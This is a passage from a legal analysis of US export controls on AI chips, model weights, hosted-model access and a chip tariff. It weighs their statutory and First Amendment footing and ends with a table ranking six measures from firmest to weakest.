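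The government's main reply is that it controls what a model can do, not what anyone says with it. If weights can find and exploit flaws in a power company's software, the danger does not depend on anyone's opinions. Courts also give weight to official judgments about national security. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a statute that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, accepting the government's concern about China collecting users' data. But Congress had passed that law specifically about TikTok, which is a stronger basis than an official's letter to one company.

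The reply works better for some controls than for others. Requiring a license to send secret weights to a foreign company burdens little speech, because the developer is selling a product it does not want the public to see. A ban on publishing weights would burden much more speech, and the gun cases would be the government's best support. The Anthropic order was the least suited to the danger it addressed. It stopped all foreigners from using the models for any purpose, although Anthropic's tests suggested a Chinese model could find the same flaws.

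The procedure was also poor. Rozenshtein called the order a "standardless export letter," and the *Bernstein* panel faulted the encryption rules for giving officials unlimited discretion and for lacking court review. ECRA's exemption from the APA, which protects BIS well in a dispute over the Entity List, could therefore count against the agency in a case about speech.

### From firmest to weakest

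The ranking below assumes that a plaintiff with a real injury gets a judge to consider the merits. It does not account for the chance that anyone will sue, which is low for the payments.

The data center rule ranks third because it combines two controls. Requiring a license for new chips going to a center abroad is close to what BIS has always done, but treating a new Chinese customer as a transfer of chips already installed is hard to justify. BIS announced that other parts of the government wrote the rule, so a challenger might also object that ECRA assigns that work to the Commerce Secretary. That objection would probably fail because Congress gave the underlying power to the President, who can direct one department to follow instructions from others.

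The order on hosted models and the chip tariff, which take the last two places, were the hardest to rank. The order had less statutory support, since the law behind the tariff does authorize duties. But a court could uphold a narrower control on access, such as one limited to foreign intelligence services, and Congress could authorize a broader one, whereas it cannot authorize a tax on exports. ECRA's exemption from ordinary court review would not cover the tariff either.

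| Rank | Measure | Main support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | License requirement for listed chips | ECRA orders the President to control exports of goods, and *Learning Resources* does not disturb bans on trade | Hardly any; a dispute over thresholds is about policy |
| 2 | Entity List | ECRA requires a list, and the D.C. Circuit has upheld a broad reading of it | Thin evidence in individual cases, which courts can seldom examine |
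| 3 | End-use control on data centers abroad | BIS may attach conditions to chips that it already controls | Chips already installed, where nothing moves when a customer changes |
| 4 | Control on closed weights (none in force since November 2026) | Sending a file abroad is an export, and ECRA covers software and technology | The exemption for information, and some First Amendment risk |
| 5 | Control on access to hosted models | The rule on foreign military intelligence, if BIS limits the control to real risks | Users receive no copy of the model, and a broad ban restricts speech |
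| 6 | Payment for licenses through a tariff | Section 232 authorizes duties on imports | ECRA's ban on license fees and the Constitution's ban on export taxes |
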